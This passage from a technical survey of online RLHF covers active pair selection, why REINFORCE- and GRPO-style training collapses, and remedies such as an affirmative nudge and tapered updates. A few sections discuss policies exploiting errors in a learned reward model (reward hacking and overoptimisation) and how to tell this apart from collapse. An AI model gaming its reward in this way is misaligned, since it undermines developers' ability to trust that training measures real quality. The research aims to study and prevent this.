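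One of their rules, called infomax, was the same maximum-variance rule that Asghari and colleagues later used. It did very well early on but later fell far short of another rule, double Thompson sampling. The researchers suspected that infomax wasted comparisons on responses that could not be the best. For example, if the heads all score A and B as the two strongest responses but differ widely on which of two bad ones, C and D, is worse, infomax would select C and D for comparison.

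Double Thompson sampling draws one head at random and takes its favourite response, then keeps drawing heads until one has a different favourite. It would never select C or D in this example, because neither is any head's favourite. Infomax's weakness may matter less when the policy improves during training and writes fewer bad responses. But the 2026 comparison did not include double Thompson sampling, and infomax's early advantage is an uncertain basis for a forecast 50 times further out.

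### Limits of the experiment

The same simulator provided the training choices and judged the results, so the experiment measures how quickly a policy learns one model's preferences. Asghari and colleagues do give an example of a real improvement on a multiple-choice problem about walking speeds. The policy trained offline made an algebra mistake and concluded that none of the options was correct, while the policy trained with information-directed exploration found the right answer, 50 km. But Asghari and colleagues deliberately chose simple, extreme examples, so this one doesn't show how often such improvements occur.

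Real annotators would also make the loop harder to run. Collecting 20,000 choices in batches of 64 would mean waiting for people more than 300 times, with both models idle or working from older data during each wait. A simulator labels each batch immediately and avoids the problem with careless annotators that Ziegler and colleagues had in 2019.

Asghari and colleagues gave the offline baseline an advantage by selecting its best checkpoint, which protects it from overoptimisation and makes the reported saving more conservative. In practice, finding that checkpoint would require additional human judgements.

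The results do not include a curve of KL from the SFT model, so it is unclear whether the online policy gained more for the same drift or drifted further, which the moving anchor permits. Win rates alone also cannot show whether the policy lost other abilities.

Other researchers would struggle to check these results because the paper gives too little detail to reproduce the runs and Google has not released the weights of Gemini 1.5 Pro, on which the simulator depends. No replication appears to have been published by early December 2026.

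### Do other studies find similar savings?

Dwaracherla and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many choices to reach the win rate that randomly sampled pairs reached with 30,000. That result isolates the effect of choosing better pairs, because the reward model in both arms kept learning from new choices and the language model never changed. The tenfold figure from 2026 measures the combined advantage over a frozen reward model, so multiplying the two figures would be a mistake.

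Later work also trained the policy during exploration. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) introduced SEA, an online method that picks its first response by Thompson sampling. It can pick the second the same way or by choosing the response with the largest variance in predicted preference.

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) cites Asghari and colleagues but does not compare its method with theirs. It addresses how to choose which prompts need labels, a question they left for future research. For each prompt, twenty reward heads vote for the best of twenty responses. If the votes are widely split, an outside judge compares two of the responses. Otherwise, the ensemble of heads labels a pair itself. These synthetic labels train only the policy, so the reward model is not trained on its own mistakes.

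On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AERO reached a length-adjusted AlpacaEval score of 40.6 with 6,600 outside labels. SEA reached the same score with 9,300, while Online DPO scored 40.5 with 38,400, nearly six times as many as AERO. By the end of training, AERO and SEA both scored 44.4, AERO with 18,300 labels and SEA with 27,300. These results are from single runs, and a deterministic reward model supplied the labels. Real preferences are noisier. The simulator used by Dwaracherla and colleagues, for instance, gave the same answer to a repeated question only about 62% of the time.

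The benefit was much smaller on another benchmark, Arena-Hard. After an adjustment for length and formatting, the starting model scored 17.0, AERO 17.2 and online DPO 17.7, with overlapping confidence intervals. Over three runs with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, AERO used fewer outside labels than online DPO (82,000 compared with 192,000) but more computation (about 160 GPU-hours compared with 67), so whether it saves money depends on the price of a label.

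Choosing which prompts to send to the judge seemed to help. When the researchers sent the same proportion of prompts at random, the 1-billion-parameter model had a lower average win rate at every label budget they compared. In a separate check, the synthetic labels matched the judge on only 76% of pairs.

Other exploration methods have produced smaller gains. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus to the DPO loss for kinds of response that past comparisons cover poorly. After three rounds, its win rate was 74.1% on prompts like those in training, against 72.5% for ordinary DPO, and 92.8% against 91.2% on AlpacaEval prompts. After two rounds, it was still behind three rounds of ordinary DPO on both measures, so it saved less than a third of the labels if the rounds were equally large. Its lead was larger,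 at 5.4 points, on AlpacaEval's own score, which comes from a different judge.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues found little or no gain from active selection in online DPO. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters and tested several judges, including versions of GPT-5. Random pairs generally gave similar win rates, and active selection made each training cycle take about twenty times as long. They suggest that a modern model's own responses are already varied and informative enough for random sampling to work well.

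Their selection rule was very different from information-directed exploration, though. It first kept the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, then chose the pairs with the largest gap between the policy's implied rewards. A large gap means that the policy already strongly favours one response. Information-directed exploration selects pairs on which an ensemble disagrees, so the negative result doesn't contradict the findings of Asghari and colleagues. It does show that active selection doesn't always beat choosing pairs at random.

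Oh and colleagues also measured accuracy on general benchmarks, since win rates can miss a decline there. With a weak judge, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons with the SFT model while their average benchmark accuracy fell by over ten points. Active selection was most useful in runs like these. On a harmlessness task with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, policies trained with random selection lost an average of 12.4 points of benchmark accuracy, compared with 0.4 points for active selection. The random-selection results varied greatly between runs because some runs collapsed.

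## Why does REINFORCE-style training suddenly collapse?

Some online runs improve for hundreds of steps and then lose most of their gains within a few dozen more. Asghari and colleagues saw this "tanking" when they left out the affirmative nudge, and other teams have seen it with GRPO and PPO. Most of the possible causes involve lowering the probability of poor responses for too long or too fast. Much of the evidence comes from mathematics and agent tasks with checkable results, not from learned preferences.

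### What a collapse looks like in the logs

*Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) defines collapse numerically for training with checkable rewards. A collapse begins at a given step if the reward falls below half its value at that step within the next 50 gradient steps and stays there for at least ten consecutive steps.

*R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows the logs of a GRPO run that failed on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The reward began to improve around step 100 but levelled off at about 0.4. Near step 190, the gradient norm, which measures the size of the proposed parameter change, jumped above 400. After step 200, the KL divergence from the reference model exceeded 10. The run trained an agent on success or failure reported by the simulation, not on preferences.

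GRPO's built-in limit was also clipping 30% of the updates. On the first update from a fresh batch, the current policy and the behaviour policy give every token the same probability, so nothing is clipped. Clipping 30% of the updates means that the two policies had diverged considerably. The failed run may have used old responses, since its plateau resembles the peak of 0.389 that the paper reports for a collapsed run that refreshed the behaviour policy every ten steps. GRPO scored 0.720 with a refresh at every step.

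Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, can rise or fall when training collapses. It rose sharply at the start of the collapses in *Entropy Dynamics*. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, entropy more commonly drops from about 0.4 to below 0.05, the responses become identical, and the KL spikes.

| Log | When the policy scatters | When the policy narrows |
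|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Rises sharply | Falls towards zero |
| Responses | Increasingly random | Nearly identical |
| Gradient norm | Spikes | Can fall almost to zero |
| KL from the reference | Rises quickly | Spikes, and may fall later without any recovery |

GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of responses. If every response in the group gets the same reward, each reward equals the average and the reward term of the gradient is zero. A KL penalty can then pull the policy back towards the reference model, which lowers the logged KL and makes training look healthier even though the policy is learning nothing about the task.

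Large swings in response length can also be a warning sign of collapse. In *Ring-lite* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model, length varied greatly from step to step, which changed the number of tokens in each update and produced spikes in the gradient norm. The reward then fell abruptly and did not recover. Models trained for more epochs of SFT collapsed earlier.

### The update for a pair of responses

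The update that Asghari and colleagues started from shows how much of this training consists of pushing responses down. Let p be the reward model's predicted probability that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂. Leaving out the KL penalty, the update for the pair in this order is

(p − ½) ∇ log π(y₁)

The algorithm also uses the pair in reverse order. The predicted probability that people prefer y₂ is 1 − p, so the second update is

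((1 − p) − ½) ∇ log π(y₂) = −(p − ½) ∇ log π(y₂)

Adding the two gives

(p − ½) [∇ log π(y₁) − ∇ log π(y₂)]

If p is 0.9, training pushes y₁ up and y₂ down, each with a weight of 0.4. The two weights always cancel, however good or bad the responses are, so if two excellent answers differ slightly, training still pushes one up and the other down.

Training on groups has the same structure. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, derive the update from a loss on pairs. For K responses with rewards r_i and an average reward of r̄, their algebra gives

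(1/K) Σ_i (r_i − r̄) ∇ log π(y_i) = (1/K²) Σ_{i<j} (r_i − r_j) [∇ log π(y_i) − ∇ log π(y_j)]

GRPO divides the weights by the standard deviation, which changes their size but not the ratios between them. As in offline DPO, both responses in a pair can become less likely while the gap between them grows.

### Why pushing down has no natural stopping point

A language model turns scores, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function. To see what repeated updates do, we can treat each whole response as one option with its own logit, l(y). Then

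∂ log π(y)/∂ l(y) = 1 − π(y)

How strongly one update moves a response's logit depends on the response's current probability. When training pushes a response up, the effect shrinks as the response becomes more likely, from 0.5 at a probability of 50% to 0.1 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. When training pushes a response down, the effect grows as the response becomes less likely, from 0.5 at 50% to 0.9 at 10% and 0.999 at 0.1%. The logit can keep falling without limit because the probability can approach zero without reaching it.

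*Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for repeated training on the same response. Each update that raises the response's probability leaves the next one weaker or unchanged, if the steps are small enough. An update that lowers the probability never makes the next one weaker. In the softmax case, the probability of the rejected response falls exponentially with the number of updates.

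Fresh sampling normally limits the damage, because a policy rarely generates a response it has learned to avoid. If a bad response has a probability of 0.1%, the average push on its logit with fresh samples is 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.001, times the weight of the update. But if training reuses an old batch in which 30% of the samples were that response, the average push is about 0.3 times the weight, which is 300 times as large, even though the policy has almost stopped generating the response.

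Choosing extreme pairs can weaken this limit even when the responses are fresh. Asghari and colleagues sample sixteen responses and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. If the policy gives a very bad response 1% of the time, about 15% of groups of sixteen will contain one, compared with 2% of random pairs. The selected responses also no longer follow the policy's distribution, so a baseline can change the average update.

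Lowering one response's probability must raise the probability of others. In the softmax model, an update that lowers one option's logit raises the other logits in proportion to their current probabilities. Whether entropy rises or falls depends on which option is lowered. For example, three possible next tokens might have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. An update with a weight of −1 on the first token changes the probabilities to 44%, 44% and 12%, and entropy rises from 0.90 to 0.98 nats. The same update on the third token instead changes them to 71%, 26% and 3%, and entropy falls to 0.69 nats.

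This can explain why some collapsing policies scatter and others narrow. Shi and colleagues describe policies that scatter. On a hard task, most responses in a group fail, and the policy often assigns high probability to the wrong tokens. Training lowers the probability of those tokens, but too few responses succeed for it to shift that probability to their tokens, so it spreads over the vocabulary. An intervention in *Entropy Dynamics* supports the idea that these updates matter. Suppressing tokens whose updates were likely to raise entropy a lot made training more stable, while suppressing those whose updates were likely to lower it a lot made collapse happen sooner.

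### How stale responses make the baseline matter

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, work out what happens when the responses come from a fixed behaviour policy μ. They use plain REINFORCE without correcting for the difference between μ and the current policy π. The average update is

E_{y∼μ} [(r(y) − V) ∇ log π(y)]

where V is the baseline. Let V_μ be the average reward under μ. On fresh responses, V affects only the noise, but here it determines the policy that training ends with. If V is below V_μ, a softmax policy converges to

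π_final(y) = max(μ(y)(r(y) − V) − τ, 0) / (V_μ − V)

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The starting policy does not appear in the formula.

Suppose the behaviour policy samples three responses equally often, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, so V_μ is 0.6. With a baseline of 0.3, the values of μ(y)(r(y) − V) are 0.233, 0.167 and −0.1. Subtracting a τ of 0.05 and replacing negative results with zero leaves 0.183, 0.117 and 0. Dividing by V_μ − V, which is 0.3, gives the trained policy's final probabilities, which are about 0.61, 0.39 and 0 wherever training starts.

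| Baseline | Reward 1 | Reward 0.8 | Reward 0 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 0.7, usual outcome | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.7, second response far ahead at the start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

With a baseline of 0.7, the push down on the worst response outweighs the two pushes up combined. Suppressing the worst response raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so a response that is already common gains most. The logit of the best response, y₁, grows at a rate of 0.1 + 0.1π(y₁), and that of the second-best, y₂, at 0.033 + 0.1π(y₂). If the second-best response starts more than 67 percentage points ahead, it grows faster and eventually takes all the probability. A policy that starts at 90% on the second-best response and 5% on the best therefore never recovers the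 best one.

The change is more abrupt with many responses. In a test with 100 options and an average reward of 0.54, the final policy kept many options for every baseline below the average, but only one for baselines at or above it. Repeating the training for 40 rounds, each starting from the previous round's policy, could not restore lost options. Training with baselines just below the average, such as 0.525, also ended with a lower reward than training with baselines at or below 0.5. A baseline below the average guarantees that a round of training does not reduce the average reward, but repeated rounds may still fail to find the best response.

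Huo and colleagues reach the same threshold by comparing the total weight of the pushes up with the total weight of the pushes down. When the pushes up are stronger, training can settle at a stable point. That point moves further away as the pushes down approach the same strength, and when the two are equal the policy drifts without stopping. The difference between the two totals is the average of r(y) − V, which is V_μ − V, so they are equal exactly when the baseline V is the average reward V_μ. Group averages and two-way pairs put training exactly at this threshold, which is harmless on fresh responses but dangerous on stale ones.

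Yao and colleagues give an example in which training at the threshold fails even though the starting policy has no strong preference. Three responses have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and the behaviour policy samples them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time, so the average reward is 0.58. The total push on each response is its frequency times its reward minus the average, which gives −0.174, 0.132 and 0.042. Training ends up favouring the second-best response because it is sampled six times as often as the best.

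### Do language models behave this way?

Arnal and colleagues tested the threshold by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. The responses came from a copy of the model updated only every 250 steps. When the baseline was the group's average reward, all seven runs collapsed. Seven runs with the baseline 0.1 lower were more stable. Raising the baseline above the average made the model collapse sooner.

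The theory predicts the loss of diversity better than the loss of accuracy. In the softmax example, a policy that narrows to one response can still earn a high reward, but Llama's accuracy fell sharply even on its training problems. Arnal and colleagues suggest that a language model needs varied behaviour because it must solve many different problems with the same parameters. Their theorem treats each prompt separately, so it does not include this effect.

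Staleness does not always lead to collapse. Shi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on ALFWorld and refreshed the behaviour policy every 1, 5, 10 or 20 steps. GRPO collapsed at the 10-step interval but not at the 20-step interval. Online policy mirror descent, a related method, collapsed at every interval above one step on ALFWorld, and in mathematics it collapsed even at one step. Older responses seem to raise the risk, but a single run is weak evidence for the exact age at which training becomes unsafe.

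### Two warning signs

The usual correction for stale responses is importance weighting, which multiplies each update by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the behaviour policy's. GRPO does this for each token. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, tested the extreme case of using each set of responses for 1,024 updates. With GRPO's standard limits on the ratio, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving early because the limits blocked many updates. With much looser limits, it learned quickly at first, then collapsed.

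Before the collapse, the average ratio for tokens in low-reward responses dropped sharply, while in stable runs it stayed close to one. A falling ratio means tokens that were plausible under the behaviour policy have become very unlikely, so training has probably suppressed them too far.

The collapse came mostly from the tokens that follow heavily suppressed ones. Tian and colleagues looked for tokens in low-reward responses whose ratio had fallen below a tiny threshold, such as 0.0001. Removing only these tokens from the update did not prevent the collapse, but removing the tokens after them did. A suppressed token's tiny ratio makes its own update very small. But a later token can have an ordinary ratio, such as 0.9, even though the current policy is 10,000 times less likely to write the text before it. Training then makes a nearly full-sized update in a context that the policy would hardly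 ever reach.

Weighting whole responses avoids this error but makes the updates noisier. The weight w of a response is the product of the ratios of all its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the response has a weight of about 21,000. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, measure the problem with the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

A batch of 64 responses with equal weights has an effective sample size (ESS) of 64. If 60 of the weights fall to 0.01 and the other four rise to 8, the ESS falls to about 4. The variance of the update is roughly proportional to 1/ESS, so it would be about 15 times higher.

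Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a behaviour policy up to ten steps old. They capped each weight at 8, the cap that had delayed collapse longest in their earlier tests. The effective sample size declined, then plunged. The KL between the two policies spiked, and reward and accuracy on held-out problems dropped. On a longer task with tool use, a lag of only two steps led to a brief spike in the gradient norm and then a rapid collapse.

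Noise cannot be the only cause of these failures. In the 100-option test by Arnal and colleagues, the policy was trained on the exact average update, with no sampling noise, and still lost its diversity. Importance weighting removes much of the systematic error caused by stale responses but adds noise, so either can make a run fail, depending on how it handles those responses. A drop in effective sample size may also be partly a symptom, since it occurs whenever the current policy and the behaviour policy move apart for any reason.

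### Two programs, one model

Responses can be off-policy even when they come from the latest version of the model. Developers usually generate text with one program, such as vLLM, and compute the updates with another, such as FSDP. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two programs give the same token slightly different probabilities, even with the same parameters, because they do the arithmetic differently and with different precision. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network, because a tiny numerical difference can change which parts the model uses.

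The average difference is a poor measure of the risk. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found small average differences in each batch, but for a few extreme tokens the difference in probability reached 1.0, meaning that one program gave the token a probability near 1 and the other gave it a probability near 0.

*LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, says that a few such tokens, or even one, often triggered the collapse of a whole sequence. The sampling program might give such a token a probability above 0.4 and the training program about 0.01, while the average difference for the other tokens in the sequence was around 0.001. Batches with more of these tokens also tended to have higher entropy and larger gradients. One of these tokens can have the same effect as the suppressed tokens in Tian and colleagues'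 experiments, because everything after it follows text to which the training program gives a very low probability.

The correlation between mismatch and instability does not show which causes the other. According to *Beyond Precision* (2026), the mismatch changes as training proceeds. An unstable policy may therefore increase the mismatch between the two programs, which produces worse updates.

### Noisy and unbounded learned rewards

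A program that checks answers usually gives one of two fixed rewards, but an ordinary reward model's scores have no upper or lower limit, so a single overrated response can make training suppress reasonable ones. Suppose four acceptable responses get scores of 1, 2, 3 and, by mistake, 100. The average is 26.5, so REINFORCE with the group average as its baseline makes the first three less likely, with negative weights of about 24 to 26 in size.

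GRPO prevents such large weights by dividing by the standard deviation, but this can magnify small errors. Two responses with scores of 5.00 and 5.01 receive weights of −1 and 1, the same as two responses with scores of 1 and 9. Even if the 0.01 difference is noise in the reward model, GRPO still makes a full-sized update in a random direction.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found that a lower ceiling on the reward reduced reward exploitation in PPO. A ten-times-stronger KL penalty had a similar effect, lowering the proxy reward while raising the win rate. This combination is mainly evidence about overoptimisation, although the paper treats it as evidence of greater stability. Bounded signals are also not enough to prevent collapse. Online training with the pairwise update still collapsed, even though p − ½ always lies between −½ and ½.

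Collapse can also depend on how training divides a reward within a response. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B with PPO on Anthropic's preference data. Methods that split a learned reward among individual tokens collapsed at larger learning rates, while splitting it among sentences was comparatively stable. They suspect that a score for a whole response contains too little information to rate each token, so dividing it more finely amplifies its errors. Their own method, which first splits the reward among sentences and then makes limited adjustments to tokens, ended with the highest KL but did not collapse, so high KL alone is a poor warning sign.

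### Collapse or overoptimisation?

Overoptimisation is usually gradual, and the proxy reward keeps rising while it happens. In a collapse, the proxy reward normally falls along with quality, because the policy has become bad even at what training rewards. Developers can tell the two apart by plotting the training reward beside an independent measure of quality, such as human judgements, a gold reward model or a held-out benchmark.

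| Training reward | Independent measure | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Real improvement |
| Rises | Falls | Overoptimisation |
| Falls sharply and stays low | Falls sharply and stays low | Collapse |

As a second test, the developer can restart from a checkpoint saved before quality fell, using the same reward model but fresh responses and a lower learning rate, and compare the two runs at the same training reward. If quality starts to fall at about the same reward, the reward model is probably at fault. If the new run passes that point with no drop in quality, the earlier updates were probably the cause. The test is not decisive, because a lower learning rate may only delay a collapse, and the path of training can affect how much a policy exploits its reward.

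Both failures can occur in the same project. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model trained in five rounds. Its internal reward rose from 0.24 to 0.66 through the fourth round, but its scores on outside agent tasks fell after the second because of overoptimisation. In the fifth round, all four responses in a group became nearly identical, and the gradient norm dropped from about 0.15 to 0.003. The KL fell from 0.74 to 0.055, which might have looked like a recovery. The KL also measured the distance from the previous round's policy instead of the original model, so it was a poor guide to when to stop.

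The term "collapse" can be confusing here because *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) uses "pattern collapse" for a failure in PPO, after which the reward model's scores developed a long tail. A change in the spread of scores does not show whether the responses became better or worse, so an independent measure of quality is still needed.

### Which causes apply to learned preferences?

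| Possible cause | Evidence with learned preference rewards | Evidence from other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Too much weight on pushing responses down | Tanking in the experiments by Asghari and colleagues | Arnal and colleagues on mathematics; Shi and colleagues on agent tasks |
| Stale responses | Not tested separately | Arnal and colleagues, Tian and colleagues and Huang and colleagues on mathematics |
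| Mismatch between programs | Not tested separately | Mainly training for reasoning |
| Noisy or unbounded rewards | Not shown directly | Less relevant when a program gives fixed rewards |
| Reward split among tokens | *S2T-RLHF* | Not tested in these studies |

Stale responses and mismatched programs can also affect RLHF, since neither problem depends on where the reward comes from. But tasks with checkable answers often involve long chains of reasoning, and small differences in probability accumulate over more tokens, so the same lag may be less dangerous for short chat responses.

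The evidence on lowering the probability of responses is more direct, because the affirmative nudge was enough to stop the tanking that Asghari and colleagues saw with a learned reward. Large delays cannot explain the failure, since their policy trained on responses from its current or very recent version. Selecting extreme pairs may have contributed, but they did not test this separately. All the preferences came from a simulator.

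## What keeps online training stable?

Asghari and colleagues stopped the collapse in their experiments with an "affirmative nudge", a small constant ε added to the weight of every update. This biases training towards making sampled responses more likely. Several other remedies weaken the updates that make bad responses less likely, and some change the reward or the pace of training instead. Most of these remedies prevent or delay collapse, but few stop a policy from exploiting errors in its reward model.

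### How the nudge changes a pair

Let p again be the reward model's predicted probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂. Training uses each pair in both orders, so both responses receive the constant:

weight on y₁ = (p − ½) + ε

weight on y₂ = (½ − p) + ε

Asghari and colleagues do not publish their value of ε, so suppose it is 0.05 and p is 0.7. The weights change from +0.20 and −0.20 to +0.25 and −0.15, and both responses become more likely than they would without the nudge. The gap between the weights is still 0.40, so the policy learns as much as before about which response is better. If the reward model barely distinguishes the two responses, with p at 0.52, the weights are +0.07 and +0.03, and training makes both responses more likely.

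The ½ in the formula acts as a baseline, so the nudge is the same as lowering the baseline from 0.50 to 0.45. Arnal and colleagues had found that a baseline slightly below the average reward made training on stale responses more stable. But Asghari and colleagues used almost entirely fresh responses in their experiments.

### Why would a constant make any difference?

With fresh responses, adding a constant should not change the average update, for the same reason that a baseline does not. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) proves that it only adds noise, which grows with the square of the constant once the constant is large. In the example above, the average squared weight rises from 0.04 to 0.0425, or about 6%. The constant should therefore not help, yet adding it prevented a collapse.

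The argument assumes that the responses come from exactly the policy being trained, that nobody selects among them, and that each step is very small. The algorithm departs from these assumptions in several ways. Asghari and colleagues did not test which departures matter, so the explanations below are inferences.

One candidate is pairing the highest-scoring response in each sample with the lowest-scoring one. Suppose the policy gives very good responses 10% of the time, very bad ones 10% and middling ones 80%. The highest-scoring of sixteen responses will be very good about 81% of the time, and the lowest-scoring will be very bad equally often. The selected responses are then about 41% very good, 41% very bad and 18% middling. A constant upward push on all the selected responses moves probability from middling responses to both extremes. This cancels part of the downward push on very bad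 responses, so training suppresses them more slowly.

The way the policy samples text could also matter. It draws each token of a response from the five most likely tokens, but the update formula uses the model's full distribution. Even if those five tokens have only 90% of the probability in the full distribution, they still make up 100% of the samples. Raising a sampled token's probability then tends to move probability from the other tokens to these five, and lowering it moves some back. A positive constant leaves a net pull towards the five, which would counteract a policy that is spreading its probability over the vocabulary. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) gives the more general result that a constant shift changes the entropy when the samples are more or less concentrated than the policy, with the direction determined by the type of mismatch.

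Reusing responses would have a similar effect, since the policy moves away from the model that generated them. Reuse is a less likely explanation here, because the policy generates new responses before its second gradient step. It could matter more in PPO, which often takes several gradient steps on each batch.

Finally, real training steps are not very small, and they do not follow the gradient exactly. Asghari and colleagues use AdamW, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a weak but consistent gradient can move a parameter as far as a strong one. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) work out how this affects tokens that never appear in a batch in *Don't Let Gains FADE*. Raising the probability of a sampled token slightly lowers the probabilities of unsampled tokens, and lowering it slightly raises them. When these effects do not cancel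 out, ordinary gradient descent has a negligible effect on rare tokens, but Adam moves them all by about the same amount, in a direction that depends only on whether the upward or downward updates to sampled tokens are stronger overall.

Without the nudge, the two weights in a pair cancel, but their sum over all tokens does not if the responses differ in length. If the winner has 100 tokens and the loser has 300, weights of +0.20 and −0.20 sum to −40. The nudge in the example reduces this imbalance to −20. It could limit how much probability moves to words the policy never uses, at least when losing responses are longer. An experiment could test these explanations by removing the departures one at a time and checking whether the nudge still helps.

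### A lower baseline as pessimism

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, give a theoretical reason to lower the baseline when the responses come from a fixed behaviour policy μ. Let R be the reward after subtracting the KL penalty, and R̄ its average for a prompt. Lowering the baseline from R̄ to R̄ − δ splits the average update into two parts:

E_μ[(R − R̄) ∇ log π(y)] + δ E_μ[∇ log π(y)]

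The first part is the ordinary update. The second is SFT on every response sampled from the behaviour policy μ, regardless of reward, so it pulls the current policy back towards μ. If μ gives a response 20% of the time and the current policy gives it 2% of the time, the second part raises that response's logit by 0.18δ on average. The pull disappears when the two policies match and grows as they move apart.

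Researchers in offline reinforcement learning call this kind of caution pessimism. Suppose a dataset shows a reward of 0.6 for response A and 0.5 for response B, but contains no example of response C. A learner that predicts a reward of 0.9 for C may switch to it and do badly. A pessimistic learner evaluates each policy under the least favourable reward function that fits the data, so a policy that depends on C scores poorly.

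Cao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, lowering the baseline solves this kind of worst-case problem. The two are linked by DPO's implied reward. Making the sampled responses more likely leaves less probability for responses outside the data, which lowers their implied reward.

With the average reward as the baseline, the guarantee requires data that cover every policy training might produce. With the lower baseline, the data only need to cover one good policy, and the trained policy will do nearly as well as that one. In both cases the error shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts. Neither result helps if the behaviour policy never produces good responses.

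The theorem does not apply directly to the nudge. It assumes a fixed behaviour policy, a KL penalty towards a reference model and training that reaches the exact minimum of its loss. It also requires the shift to shrink as the dataset grows. With 10,000 prompts and eight responses to each, the shift would be only about 0.004, whereas Asghari and colleagues describe their nudge simply as a small constant. The split into two parts still holds for the nudge, so the nudge pulls the policy towards the samples whenever the two differ.

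Pessimism also doesn't protect against a flawed reward model. The theory assumes that the observed rewards are correct, and the pessimism applies only to responses that are missing from the data. If the reward model overrates a response that the behaviour policy often produces, the extra SFT makes that response more common.

The same analysis shows why a KL penalty helps with stale responses. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, the reward minus the penalty is the same for every response. In the earlier example, with rewards of 1 and 0 and β at 0.5, it is 0.72 for both. Each response's penalized reward then equals the average, so its weight is zero and training stays at the optimum whichever model wrote the responses. Without the penalty, the best policy is generally a stable stopping point only if training uses importance weights on whole responses, and those weights are very noisy.

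### When more weight on failures helps

Too much positive bias can also harm training. Decugis and colleagues varied how strongly failures count compared with successes, using models of 7 to 35 billion parameters on programming, mathematics and software engineering tasks with checkable results. Giving successes more weight made entropy collapse, because the policy kept reinforcing a few solutions it already favoured. Giving failures more weight raised entropy, but too much weight on them erased useful behaviour learned during SFT.

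They recommend starting with equal weights and adding weight to failures only if entropy falls, which is the opposite of the nudge. They weighted failures two to three times as much as usual in their 7-billion-parameter runs and 1.25 times as much in their 32-billion-parameter run. The two recommendations may apply to different kinds of collapse, since a nudge should help a policy that is scattering and extra weight on failures should help one that is narrowing. Asghari and colleagues do not report entropy, so we can't tell which kind of collapse they prevented or whether the nudge made their policy's responses less varied.

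### Letting the pushes down fade

A nudge weakens every push down by the same amount, whether the policy still gives the bad response or has almost abandoned it. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, weaken a push down only after the response has become less likely. For a response sampled from μ, their average update uses

R(y) ∇ log π(y), if R(y) ≥ 0

min(π(y)/μ(y), 1) · R(y) ∇ log π(y), if R(y) < 0

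If the policy gives a bad response a tenth as often as the behaviour policy did, that response has a tenth of its original weight. Good responses keep their full weight even when the policy rarely gives them, so training can recover a good response that the policy has nearly lost.

Plain REINFORCE on stale responses can increase its objective without limit by making bad responses less and less likely. Le Roux and colleagues prove that their objective has an upper limit, and that the limit disappears if bad responses keep any minimum weight above zero. Lowering the baseline can also limit REINFORCE's objective, but guaranteeing a limit generally requires a baseline as low as the worst reward. The worst responses then have zero weight, so the policy learns nothing from them.

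One experiment compared the tapered method with REINFORCE, PPO and DPO by training Llama 3 8B on a fixed set of its own solutions to school mathematics problems. Correct answers had a reward of 1 and incorrect ones −1, with no KL penalty. REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its solutions lacked the phrase that introduces the final answer. PPO made little progress because most responses soon fell outside its clipping limits. DPO did better, but the tapered method reached the highest accuracy. On the harder MATH dataset, the tapered method nearly doubled the original model's first-attempt accuracy.

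They also used it to train a model that checks solutions. The model's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 70.9%. Part of this gain came from formatting, since the share of verdicts the program could not read fell from 34.2% to 0.9%.

Training only on correct solutions was also stable, but much less accurate. The tapered method did best when good responses supplied about 10–20% of the weight, measured before any fading. An average-reward baseline would make that share 50%, so the best baseline was above the average reward, whereas the nudge puts it below. Bad responses evidently contain useful information, and training can use more of it once there is no danger of lowering their probability too far.

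The weight on bad responses may fade too quickly when responses are long. If each of 1,000 tokens in a bad response has become 0.5% less likely, the response keeps less than 1% of its weight, and the method becomes close to SFT on good responses. The method also needs the behaviour policy's probability for every response, and Le Roux and colleagues tested it only on mathematics. It would probably do nothing to stop exploitation of a learned reward, because an overrated response counts as good and keeps its full weight.

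### Clipping limits that adjust themselves

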